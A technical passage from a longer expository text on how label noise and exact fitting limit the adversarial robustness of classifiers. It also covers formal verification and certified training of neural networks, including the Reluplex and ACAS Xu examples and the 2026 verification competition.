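On new photographs, the annotators' random slips are unrelated to the model's mistakes, and statisticians can correct a test score for a known rate of slips. Training photographs are different because training fits the model to the records, including the wrong ones. Large neural networks can often fit every record, which is called interpolation, and still do well on new inputs. Researchers call this combination "benign overfitting", where "benign" refers to the average error. The model can still lose much of its local robustness, as a very simple classifier shows.

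### A nearest-neighbour classifier on a line

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is always "no". The training set has 10,000 inputs, scattered uniformly at random, and 1 per cent of them, about 100, are wrongly labelled "yes". A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the closest training input. It interpolates, because every training input is its own nearest neighbour.

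The test error is about 1 per cent, since the closest record is wrong with that probability. Each wrong record determines the answer on a stretch about 0.0001 wide, and 100 such stretches cover 1 per cent of the line.

Suppose someone can move the input by up to 0.01 before it reaches the classifier. The inputs within reach of $x$ form a window 0.02 wide, which contains on average 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 mislabelled training points. The probability that it contains none is about $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. For the other 86 per cent or so of inputs, some change of at most 0.01 produces a wrong answer. A verifier could not prove local robustness with the correct label at those inputs, because the property is false there.

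More data from the same annotators makes the problem worse. With 100,000 records the test error is still 1 per cent, but the window contains 20 mislabelled points on average, and almost every input is within reach of one.

The noise does this damage only because the classifier reproduces it. If the seven nearest training points vote instead, the vote goes wrong only when at least four of them are mislabelled. On a line, these seven points are always consecutive, and the probability that any given group of seven has four or more wrong labels is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. There are fewer than 10,000 such groups, so the chance that the vote is wrong anywhere on the line is below 0.35 per cent. The voting classifier therefore almost certainly disagrees with every wrong record and is robust at any radius.

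Interpolating methods more refined than the nearest neighbour have the same weakness. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) studies classifiers that fit every record but whose error still falls to the Bayes error as the data grow. With any label noise, their misclassified points eventually appear in every open region of the input space. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares the result to raisin bread, where the raisins are small regions around mislabelled points. Their total volume shrinks to zero, but there is always one nearby. The same paper describes label noise as only one of several plausible causes of adversarial examples.

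Random disturbances are less of a threat than deliberate ones. *Benefit of Interpolation in Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2022) examines a weighted nearest-neighbor method that fits every record. The method is vulnerable to changes chosen with knowledge of the data, but it keeps its advantage over ordinary voting when random corruption is sufficiently small. An interpolating model may therefore be able to meet a requirement about sensor noise even when it cannot meet the same requirement for worst-case changes.

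### A theorem for any distribution

The quantity that reached 86 per cent in the example is the adversarial risk, the probability that a random input has a wrongly classified point within a distance $\rho$:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho}(h)=P_{x\sim D}\big(\exists z:\ \|z-x\|\le\rho\ \text{and}\ h(z)\ne f(x)\big)$$

The definition treats $f(x)$ as the correct answer for every point in the ball, so it makes sense only when the radius is too small for the ball to include points of another true class. If the adversarial risk is 0.3, local robustness with the correct label holds for at most 70 per cent of inputs.

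Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a lower bound on this risk for any distribution of inputs. Take a closed and bounded region $C$ of the input space, and let $\mu(C)$ be the probability that an input falls in it. The covering number $N$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that together contain $C$. There are two classes, and chance flips each training label independently with probability $\eta$. If the number of training examples satisfies

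$$n\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all $n$ records has

$$R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho}(h)\ \ge\ \tfrac14\,\mu(C)$$

The word "every" covers networks of any architecture and any method of training them.

The proof counts mislabelled points in balls, much as the example counted them in windows.

1. One of the two true classes accounts for at least half of the probability in $C$. The proof keeps only that class.
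2. It covers this part with at most $N$ balls and discards every ball that holds less than a share $1/(2N)$ of the probability. The discarded balls hold at most half of it altogether, so the remaining balls hold at least half.
3. A training example from the chosen class lands in a given remaining ball with the wrong label with probability at least $\eta/(2N)$. About $\mu(C)n/4$ or more examples come from that class, so the probability that the ball gets no wrong label is at most $\exp(-\mu(C)\,n\,\eta/8N)$. The condition on $n$ makes this at most $\delta/(2N)$, which is small enough for all the balls to get one at once.
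4. Any two points in a ball of radius $\rho/2$ are at most $\rho$ apart. Every input of the chosen class in the ball is therefore within reach of a mislabelled training point, where an interpolating classifier gives the wrong answer.

Steps 1 and 2 each cost a factor of one half, which is where the quarter comes from.

With $\rho=0.01$, 100 intervals of width 0.01 cover the line. For $\eta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires about 664,000 examples and then guarantees a risk of at least 25 per cent. The direct calculation gave 86 per cent with 10,000 examples. The theorem's bound is much looser because it does not use the fact that the points are spread evenly.

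An earlier theorem does use such facts. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, assume that there are $s$ balls of radius $\rho/2$ which together have probability at least $c_1$, that each has probability at least $c_2/s$, and that each contains inputs of a single true class. If

$$n\ge\frac{s}{\eta\,c_2}\ln\frac{s}{\delta}$$

every interpolating classifier has adversarial risk at least $c_1$, again with probability $1-\delta$. On the line, where both constants are 1, about 76,000 examples make the risk 100 per cent.

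The earlier theorem therefore gives a stronger result when its assumptions hold. Paleka and Sanyal object that nobody knows whether such balls exist for real image datasets, and they offer some evidence against the single-class condition. Their theorem needs only a bounded region with positive probability. Apart from constants, its sample size replaces $c_2$ with the larger $c_1$, but its conclusion lacks the factor of four.

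### How many examples the theorem needs

The covering number grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and under the $L_\infty$ norm with $\rho=0.2$ the covering balls are cubes of side 0.2, five along each dimension. Covering all possible images therefore takes $5^{784}$ cubes, or about $10^{548}$. Paleka and Sanyal use a rougher estimate, which gives a requirement of more than $10^{784}$ training examples. Both numbers are far larger than the 50,000 images in the experiments they wanted to explain.

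Those experiments, by Sanyal and colleagues, did find that adversarial error rose with the rate of label noise among networks that fitted every record. Paleka and Sanyal used results for CIFAR-10 to check whether the theorem could explain the effect if real images occupied only a few of their many dimensions, which would reduce the covering number. The adversarial error reached 80 per cent with 70 per cent noise at a radius of 0.001, and with 10 per cent noise at a radius of 0.004. If images varied in $k$ dimensions, the theorem would explain these results only if $4^k$ were about 7, so $k$ would have to be about 1.4, and photographs clearly vary in more ways than that.

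No proof can close the gap without further assumptions. In their Proposition 4, Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, whose correct label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half. Their classifier gives the correct label everywhere except at the mislabelled training points, where it repeats the wrong one. It interpolates up to $1.01^d$ examples, yet for any radius below one quarter its adversarial risk tends to zero as $d$ grows. In high dimensions, a new point almost never lies close to any training point. For $d=3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion.

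No ordinary training procedure would produce a classifier with isolated wrong points, and this may be why real networks do worse than the theorem predicts. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with inputs on a line within a plane. Their models misclassify only a very small stretch of the line around each mislabelled point, but the wrong region widens just above the line, like the head of a T, so a small step off the line takes many correctly classified inputs into a wrong region. In this construction, on the order of $1/\eta$ examples are enough to produce a large adversarial risk. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and the dimension.

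A real collection can also contain dense clusters, and the theorem applies to these. A fixed camera at a crossing takes many nearly identical photographs of the empty track. Suppose 20 per cent of its photographs fit in a single ball of radius $\rho/2$, so that $N=1$. With 1 per cent label noise and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires about 14,800 photographs to guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 5 per cent for any interpolating model. A direct count gives a stronger result with fewer photographs. Of 1,500 photographs, about 300 fall in the ball, and on average three of those are mislabelled. With 95 per cent probability at least one is, which is enough to put the whole 20 per cent within distance $\rho$ of an error.

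### Which records are wrong

For interpolating models, random label mistakes are only a little less harmful than mistakes chosen by an attacker. Paleka and Sanyal compare uniform noise with a poisoner, who picks where the wrong labels go. Uniform noise causes at least half the adversarial risk that the poisoner can cause, provided that the radius is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. This happens because enough random mistakes will land near every place the poisoner would have chosen.

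Human mistakes tend to cluster on unusual inputs, which makes them less harmful than mistakes spread evenly. In one example distribution, a few common kinds of input account for half of the probability, and a much larger number of rare kinds account for the rest. If mistakes occur everywhere at the same rate, every interpolating classifier has a substantial adversarial risk once the sample is large enough to put mistakes in all the common kinds. If only the rare kinds have mistakes, at double the rate, some interpolating classifier has a risk of the order of the number of common kinds divided by the number of rare ones, because each wrong record exposes only the few inputs that resemble it.

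Paleka and Sanyal tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 in which three people labelled each image and the majority label was used. About 9 per cent of these labels were wrong for CIFAR-10 and 40 per cent for CIFAR-100. They trained a standard image network until it fitted every label, then trained the same network on labels with uniform noise at the same rates. An automated search for adversarial examples succeeded more often against the networks trained on uniform noise than against those trained on the human labels. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled were also more atypical than average, measured by how much worse a model does on an image when it is left out of training.

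The comparison used only two image collections and a search that can overlook adversarial examples, but it suggests that an engineer should find out where the mistakes are as well as how many there are. At the crossing, a few wrong records among thousands of pictures of an empty track at noon could do more harm than the same number among pictures of unusual vehicles in sleet.

### Models that leave wrong records unfitted

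None of these lower bounds applies to a model that does not fit the wrong records. Sanyal and colleagues construct a case where this affects robustness. Each input lies close to a whole number, and the correct answer depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number contain an odd or even number of ones. A class of models that can express only rules of this kind cannot fit random mistakes. With enough data, the model in this class that best fits the noisy records is correct on every input, and remains correct when an input changes by less than 0.25. A more flexible class contains a model that fits every record and still has zero test error, but every model in that class that fits every record has an adversarial error of at least 10 per cent.

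Training for robustness appears to have a similar effect in practice. Sanyal and colleagues studied adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, and a related method. Both produced networks that failed to fit some of the training records. When the researchers inspected these records by hand, they found mislabelled images, even in MNIST, and correctly labelled images that were unusual. The methods could not distinguish a rare breed of dog from a cat mislabelled as a dog, and left both unfitted. This somewhat reduces ordinary accuracy, because test sets contain rare breeds too.

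In some settings, label noise is enough to make a model vulnerable, but removing the wrong labels does not by itself make a model robust. Sanyal and colleagues give a noise-free example in which a straight line, the simplest boundary between the two classes, passes too close to many inputs, while a more complicated boundary leaves room on both sides.

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting noise can make the adversarial risk grow without bound even when the true function is robust. The fitted function becomes steeper without limit, although the true function's slope is bounded. A second group of theorems concerns this steepness.

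### The law of robustness

Let the model output a score $h(x)$, positive for "person" and negative for "no person". Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$|h(x)-h(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all } x,x'$$

The score changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, so a known Lipschitz constant gives a robustness proof. If the score at $x$ is 1 and $L$ is 5, the score cannot reach zero at any point less than 0.2 away, so the prediction is the same at all those points.

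The theorem also requires a measure of noise. If the labels are +1 and −1 and 5 per cent of them are flipped at random, a predictor that knows the true class of every input minimises its expected squared error by outputting 0.9 or −0.9. Its average squared error against the recorded labels is the noise level, $\sigma^2 = 4\times0.05\times0.95=0.19$. A model whose training error is below $\sigma^2$ by some amount $\epsilon$ must have fitted part of the noise.

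Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that doing so with too few parameters makes the model steep. With high probability over the training data, every model in a class with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions to below the noise level has

$$\mathrm{Lip}(h)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Ordinary fitting takes about as many parameters as examples. Fitting with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about $nd$ parameters, which is $d$ times as many.

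Suppose the railway has 100,000 examples, each with 1,000 input values scaled so that an input has length about 1. For a network with a million parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}=\sqrt{100}=10$. A Lipschitz constant of 10 certifies a radius of 0.1 at an input with score 1, while two random inputs are about 1.4 apart. The square root falls to 1 at 100 million parameters. For an exact fit with 5 per cent flipped labels, the factor $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 0.44, and the hidden constants may change the result further, so these numbers give a scale and not a threshold.

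The proof rests on a property of high-dimensional space called isoperimetry. A distribution has it if every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its average on nearly all inputs:

$$P\big(|h(x)-\mathbb E[h]|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

A function that hardly varies is unlikely to match labels that are randomly +1 or −1. For one fixed function, the probability of matching $n$ such labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A class with $p$ parameters of moderate size behaves roughly like $e^p$ distinct functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about $\exp(p-nd/L^2)$. This probability is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least of order $nd/p$.

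The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a sphere, or from a mixture of such distributions. It also assumes that the noise level is positive, that the parameters are not extremely large, that small changes in them cause controlled changes in the function, and that the dimension is large enough. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks that violate the law by using extremely large weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) reports a proof for two-layer networks with no limit on the weights. The proof covers piecewise-linear networks, including ReLU networks, but its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor.

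It is uncertain how well the law describes real networks. Bubeck and Sellke call their own comparison "highly speculative", because nobody knows the effective dimension of a set of images. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, they assume a dimension between 15 and 150, which gives one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments they cite, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that people had trained robustly on it by 2021 had at most about a billion.

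The law concerns the steepest slope anywhere, a strict measure. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can interpolate noisy data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A model may violate any reasonable limit on its Lipschitz constant and still be locally robust at most inputs, like the classifier with isolated wrong points. The law rules out a certificate that relies on one global constant, but a proof about the neighbourhood of a particular photograph may still be possible.

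One can also avoid the law by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments that support this. Training a large network and compressing it into a small one does not help, because the small network is subject to nearly the same bound.

### Other distributions, classifiers and unseen inputs

Real data may lack isoperimetry, so Wu and colleagues dropped that assumption. They show that for any distribution on a bounded space, fitting below the noise level with $p$ parameters requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\epsilon\sqrt{n/p}$, which no longer depends on the input dimension. They conclude that about $n$ parameters may be enough for smooth fitting in general, and note that networks with a million parameters can fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 robustly. Bubeck and Sellke's larger number is consistent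 with this because it applies to inputs that do have isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues' result is only a lower bound, so it cannot establish that $n$ parameters suffice for any given dataset.

Wu and colleagues then removed the parameters from the bound as well. Any function that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\epsilon\, n^{1/d}$, because more and more points with conflicting labels crowd into the same bounded space. For MNIST, $60{,}000^{1/784}$ is about 1.01, so the bound adds nothing. The stopping-distance network has only three inputs, and a million records give $n^{1/3}=100$. The constant in the proof divides this by more than 750, so the bound proves little even there, but it indicates the trend. For robustness on very large datasets, Wu and colleagues suggest using fewer records or adding input dimensions to spread the data out. Discarding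 good records seems hard to justify when the voting classifier shows that one can keep them all without fitting each one.

The results so far are for squared error, but most practical models are classifiers. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for them. A classifier that fits its training data with fewer than about $nd$ parameters must have either a steep score or low confidence in its predictions.

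Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on unseen inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove one connection, again for squared error. Let $\hat R_0$ be the ordinary training error, and let the robust error be the average of the worst squared error within distance $\rho$ of each input. The difference between the robust error on new data and on the training data is then at least

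$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho\big)^2$$

Suppose the noise level is 0.19 and a model with a Lipschitz constant of 2 fits every training record exactly. Within a radius of 0.1 of each record, the model's score can move by at most 0.2, so its robust error on the training data is at most 0.2², or 0.04. On new data with equally noisy labels, no model can have a robust error below 0.19. An error of 0.19 does not mean that the model is often wrong, since even a perfect predictor cannot match random labels. But the model will look much more robust on the training photographs than on others, so robustness measured on fitted records is not evidence about new ones.

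More and colleagues also find that the required Lipschitz constant is still of order $n^{1/d}$ when they consider all smooth functions together. When they consider only functions with small robust error, their bound also depends on the radius. They report no experiments, so it is unclear how much this matters for trained networks.

### Which requirements to keep and which to weaken

Noise in the data does not invalidate a requirement that concerns only the learned function, but the requirement may conflict with an exact fit. Suppose one test run gave a stopping distance of 640 metres at 100 kilometres an hour, and another run with the same train on the same slope gave 610 metres at 110. A network whose estimate never decreases with speed cannot match both records. Engineers should keep the monotonicity requirement and accept some training error, because the mistake is in the measurements.

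A local robustness requirement can demand that the model give the recorded label throughout a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around every training input. No model can meet this requirement if two inputs with different labels lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, because their balls share a point. On the line with 10,000 points, a mislabelled point is on average 0.00005 from its nearest neighbour, so almost any useful radius is too large. Engineers can search for such pairs before training, then either correct those records or instead require robustness with the correct label for a stated share of new inputs. Noise alone puts no general limit on that share, but fitting the wrong records may, as it does on the line and in the dense cluster of empty-track pictures.

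The limit on how often the model may disagree with new records has to be higher than the noise rate. With 2 per cent random noise, the railway could allow about 3 per cent disagreement, which corresponds to roughly 1 per cent actual mistakes. Alternatively, it could have several people check a sample of photographs and state the limit against their corrected labels. If it cannot correct the training records, it can ask for a certificate that a prediction would stay the same even if a certain number of those records were wrong.

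Engineers should drop any requirement of zero training error when the records are noisy, especially if they also want a small Lipschitz constant. With 50,000 records and 2 per cent random noise, a model that is right about every photograph disagrees with about 1,000 records. A trained model that disagrees with none has fitted the annotators' mistakes. If a trained model disagrees with 1,000, those may be the mislabelled records, or they may include correctly labelled photographs of people in wheelchairs. Someone has to look at the photographs to find out.

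## Proving that a network meets a fixed requirement

A trained network is a formula with fixed numbers, so an engineer can try to prove mathematically that it meets a requirement concerning only the function it computes, such as an output range. This is difficult because the formula behaves differently in different parts of the input space, and the number of parts can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

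### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, short for rectified linear unit, is the larger of 0 and $z$, and a neuron is active when $z$ is positive. The requirement is that $y\ge0$ for every input. Even if an engineer tried a million inputs and found no violation, infinitely many would remain untested.

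Interval bound propagation is the proof method that requires the least computation. It works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, one layer at a time.

1. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
2. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so after ReLU it lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

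The actual range of $y$ is 0 to 2. The interval from −1 to 2 contains this range but is too wide to prove that $y$ is never negative. An output of −1 would require a sum of 0 and a difference of 1, but the sum is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and the difference is 1 only if $x_1$ is 1. Interval arithmetic does not rule out this combination because it keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and does not record that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

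A linear relaxation preserves some of the connection. If a neuron's value $z$ before ReLU lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\max(0,z)\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

On a graph, the straight line on the right joins the two ends of the bent ReLU curve. For the second neuron, $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so its output is at most $(x_1-x_2+1)/2$. Substituting this gives

$$y\ \ge\ x_1+x_2-\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}\ =\ \frac{x_1+3x_2-1}{2}\ \ge\ -\frac12$$

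The bound has improved from −1 to −½, but this still does not prove the requirement. The bound is loose because we don't know whether the second neuron is active, so we consider both cases. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the neuron is active and $y=(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$. If $x_1<x_2$, it is inactive and $y=x_1+x_2$. Neither expression is ever negative, and the two cases cover all inputs, so the requirement holds.

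Verifiers automate this procedure, which is called branch and bound. They compute a bound, stop if it is good enough, and otherwise split the problem and bound each part separately. The choice of split can determine whether the proof succeeds. Splitting on the neuron proves that $y\ge0$ with two cases, but cutting the square of inputs into small boxes and applying interval arithmetic to each would not prove it with any finite number of boxes. A box of width $w$ along the bottom edge, where $x_2=0$, gives a lower bound of $-w$, so a thousand boxes along that edge would prove only that $y\ge-0.001$ there.

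### Sound and complete verifiers

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are sound because their bounds always contain the actual range. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or disproves every property. A verifier that uses only bounds is not complete, because when it fails to prove a property, the property may be false or the bounds may just be too loose. Branch and bound over neuron states is complete for ReLU networks, because there are finitely many combinations of active and inactive neurons, and within each combination the network is a linear function that standard methods can check exactly.

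An incomplete verifier can miss a large share of the robust inputs. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an example on MNIST. A faster verifier, based on linear constraints, certified 14 per cent of the inputs. A slower one, based on semidefinite programming, certified 22 per cent in 156 minutes. It usually gives tighter bounds, but it often failed to finish its calculation. Running the faster verifier first and the slower one only on the remaining inputs certified 36 per cent in 72 minutes. Both verifiers are sound, so a certificate from either is enough. At most 48 per cent of the inputs could be robust for this network, so the true share was between 36 and 48 per cent.

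Completeness can require a lot of computation, because a network with $n$ ReLU neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive neurons. The small network has only two neurons, one of which is always active, so two cases were enough. A network with 300 neurons could have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly for every network. Such a method would also solve many other problems that have long lacked fast algorithms, because neurons can act as logic gates. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ equals 1 only when both are 1, and $1-x_1$ swaps 0 and 1. A network can therefore compute any logical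 formula, and checking whether its output can reach 1 is equivalent to checking whether any combination of true and false values satisfies the formula.

The requirement must hold even for the worst-case input within a ball around a photograph. If the ball is small, many neurons stay active or stay inactive throughout it, so the verifier does not need to split on them by checking the active and inactive cases separately. A larger ball leaves more neurons undecided, so verification usually takes longer. The requirement is also less likely to hold.

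### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Earlier network verifiers had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Each network receives five measurements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, including distance, angles and speeds. It outputs one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. They also proved local robustness around certain inputs.

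Their method, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It stores each neuron's values before and after ReLU as separate variables, and temporarily allows the second to differ from the ReLU of the first. To prove that $y$ in the small network can never be as low as −0.1, the program searches for an input that makes $y$ −0.1 or lower.

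1. It might start with both inputs at 0 and the second neuron's output at 0.1. This gives $y=-0.1$ and satisfies all the linear equations, but it violates the ReLU, because the neuron's value before ReLU is 0.
2. Raising $x_1$ to 0.1 repairs the second neuron. It also raises the first neuron's value to 0.1, and once that neuron's output follows, $y$ is back at 0.
3. If repairs like this keep failing, the program splits on the second neuron. It finds a contradiction in both cases, so no such input exists.

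Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many of the neurons during the search, which cut the number of possibilities at least tenfold. Verifiers have become much faster since then. The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test, and the 2026 competition for verifiers set 186 problems on them with a combined time limit of six hours, an average of just under two minutes each.

Engineers had designed the collision avoidance software before anyone tried to verify a network for it, so the requirements already existed. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain that these engineers formulated nine properties. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. "Directly ahead" is a range of angles, so the engineers could write the whole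 condition as five intervals and a constraint on the output.

The proofs covered every combination of measurements in the stated ranges, including combinations that no test flight had produced. They did not account for a sensor that reports the wrong distance or show whether a particular encounter needs a weak or a strong turn.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round of the annual contest, whose results the organisers presented in July. That round had 30 benchmarks with 553 networks and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The previous year's round had 25, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

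The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, while the largest network in the contest, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is, because the requirement matters just as much. Some of the 18 problems for VGGNet-16 allow a change to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers in the contest had fewer than 80,000 parameters because their developers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that recent language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16.

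Some of the requirements did not involve images. One benchmark concerned the remaining life of aircraft components, and its requirements included monotonicity and limits on the estimate for inputs in given ranges. Another concerned a network that steers a small drone, and the verifier had to help show that the drone would settle into a stable position. Until 2026, the contest's standard language for requirements could not refer to the same network twice. This made monotonicity awkward to express, since it compares the network's outputs for two inputs. A new version allows repeated references, and also allows requirements that involve several networks, as in the proposal to define "person" with a separately trained detector.

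The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Le and Cao (2026) note in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that it had also won every year from 2021 to 2025. It propagates linear bounds through the network on graphics processors, adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds, and splits on neurons where necessary. Le and Cao also report that it solved the vast majority of its successful 2025 cases within five minutes, and that allowing more time added few. An engineer whose problem is still unsolved after five minutes may do better to change the network or the requirement than to wait.

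Vibecheck took second place. Two developers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant made by Anthropic.

The competition's results are weaker evidence of soundness than they may appear. A tool scores 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, but the correct answer is usually not known in advance. When it is unknown, the organisers can penalise a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations at sampled inputs and may report a property as proved when it finds none, a method its developer describes as unsound. Two other tools include a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Even a sound method can give a wrong answer if its implementation has a bug, and a bug that produces false proofs is harder to notice than one that produces false counterexamples.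 Running two independently written verifiers on the same problem would reduce this risk.

The share of solved problems also does not measure how often networks are robust, because the people who propose benchmarks choose problems of suitable difficulty. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple verifier could already certify and images for which they had found an adversarial example, leaving the problems most likely to reveal differences between good verifiers.

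### Training a network so that a proof is possible

A network can be robust in practice and still be almost impossible to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a network on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images, in which each pixel value could change by up to 2/255. The network still classified 73 per cent of test images correctly under a strong automated attack, but a verifier given up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2 per cent of the first 500. The network may or may not be robust on the other images, so they cannot be used to support a guarantee.

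Certified training prepares a network for its verifier. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss anywhere in the ball around each training image, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Computing this worst case exactly is as hard as verification, so developers bound it from both sides:

$$\mathcal L(x_{\text{adv}})\ \le\ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(x')\ \le\ \mathcal L_{\text{int}}(x)$$

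Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the worst image that an automated attack has found, and $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ is the loss computed from interval bounds. Adversarial training uses the left side alone, and early certified training used an upper bound alone. Many recent methods minimise a mixture such as

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L(x_{\text{adv}})+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{int}}(x)$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. A variation on the small network shows why. Let

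$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

The output is never negative for any $c$ between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $-c$. Training that relies on interval bounds would therefore push $c$ towards zero, where the second neuron contributes nothing. The proof becomes trivial, but the network can no longer represent whatever that neuron was useful for. Training that allows for branch and bound afterwards can keep $c$ larger.

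Researchers have repeatedly found that loose interval bounds work best in training, even compared with tighter bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite the explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

Both 2026 papers try to recover some of the lost accuracy with a teacher, an adversarially trained network that is very hard to certify. A second network learns to imitate the teacher while interval bounds keep it verifiable. De Palma trains it to match the teacher's internal values, and Melis and colleagues train it to match the teacher's output probabilities. The table gives Melis and colleagues' results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proved that the network gives the recorded label throughout the ball.

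| Images | Radius $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary accuracy, teacher | Ordinary accuracy, certified network | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

On CIFAR-10, certification lowered ordinary accuracy relative to the teacher by about 9 percentage points at the smaller radius and about 20 at the larger. The teacher was trained adversarially, which usually reduces ordinary accuracy too, so the reduction relative to a network trained only for accuracy is probably larger. De Palma's method has slightly higher ordinary accuracy and certifies slightly fewer images. At the smaller radius on CIFAR-10, the averages over six training runs were 81.59 per cent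 ordinary accuracy and 64.43 per cent certified accuracy.

The high figure for MNIST at radius 0.3 needs care, because people saw a different digit in about a fifth of the images that Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm altered within that distance. This is much less of a concern for the photographs, where the radii are small, but a third or more of those images have no certificate. If a railway ran a level crossing using a camera that was provably stable for 65 per cent of its pictures, it would need a safe response to the other 35 per cent.

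### Properties built into the network

Engineers can sometimes choose an architecture that satisfies the requirement whatever the weights turn out to be. The simplest example is an output range. If $g$ is any network at all, then

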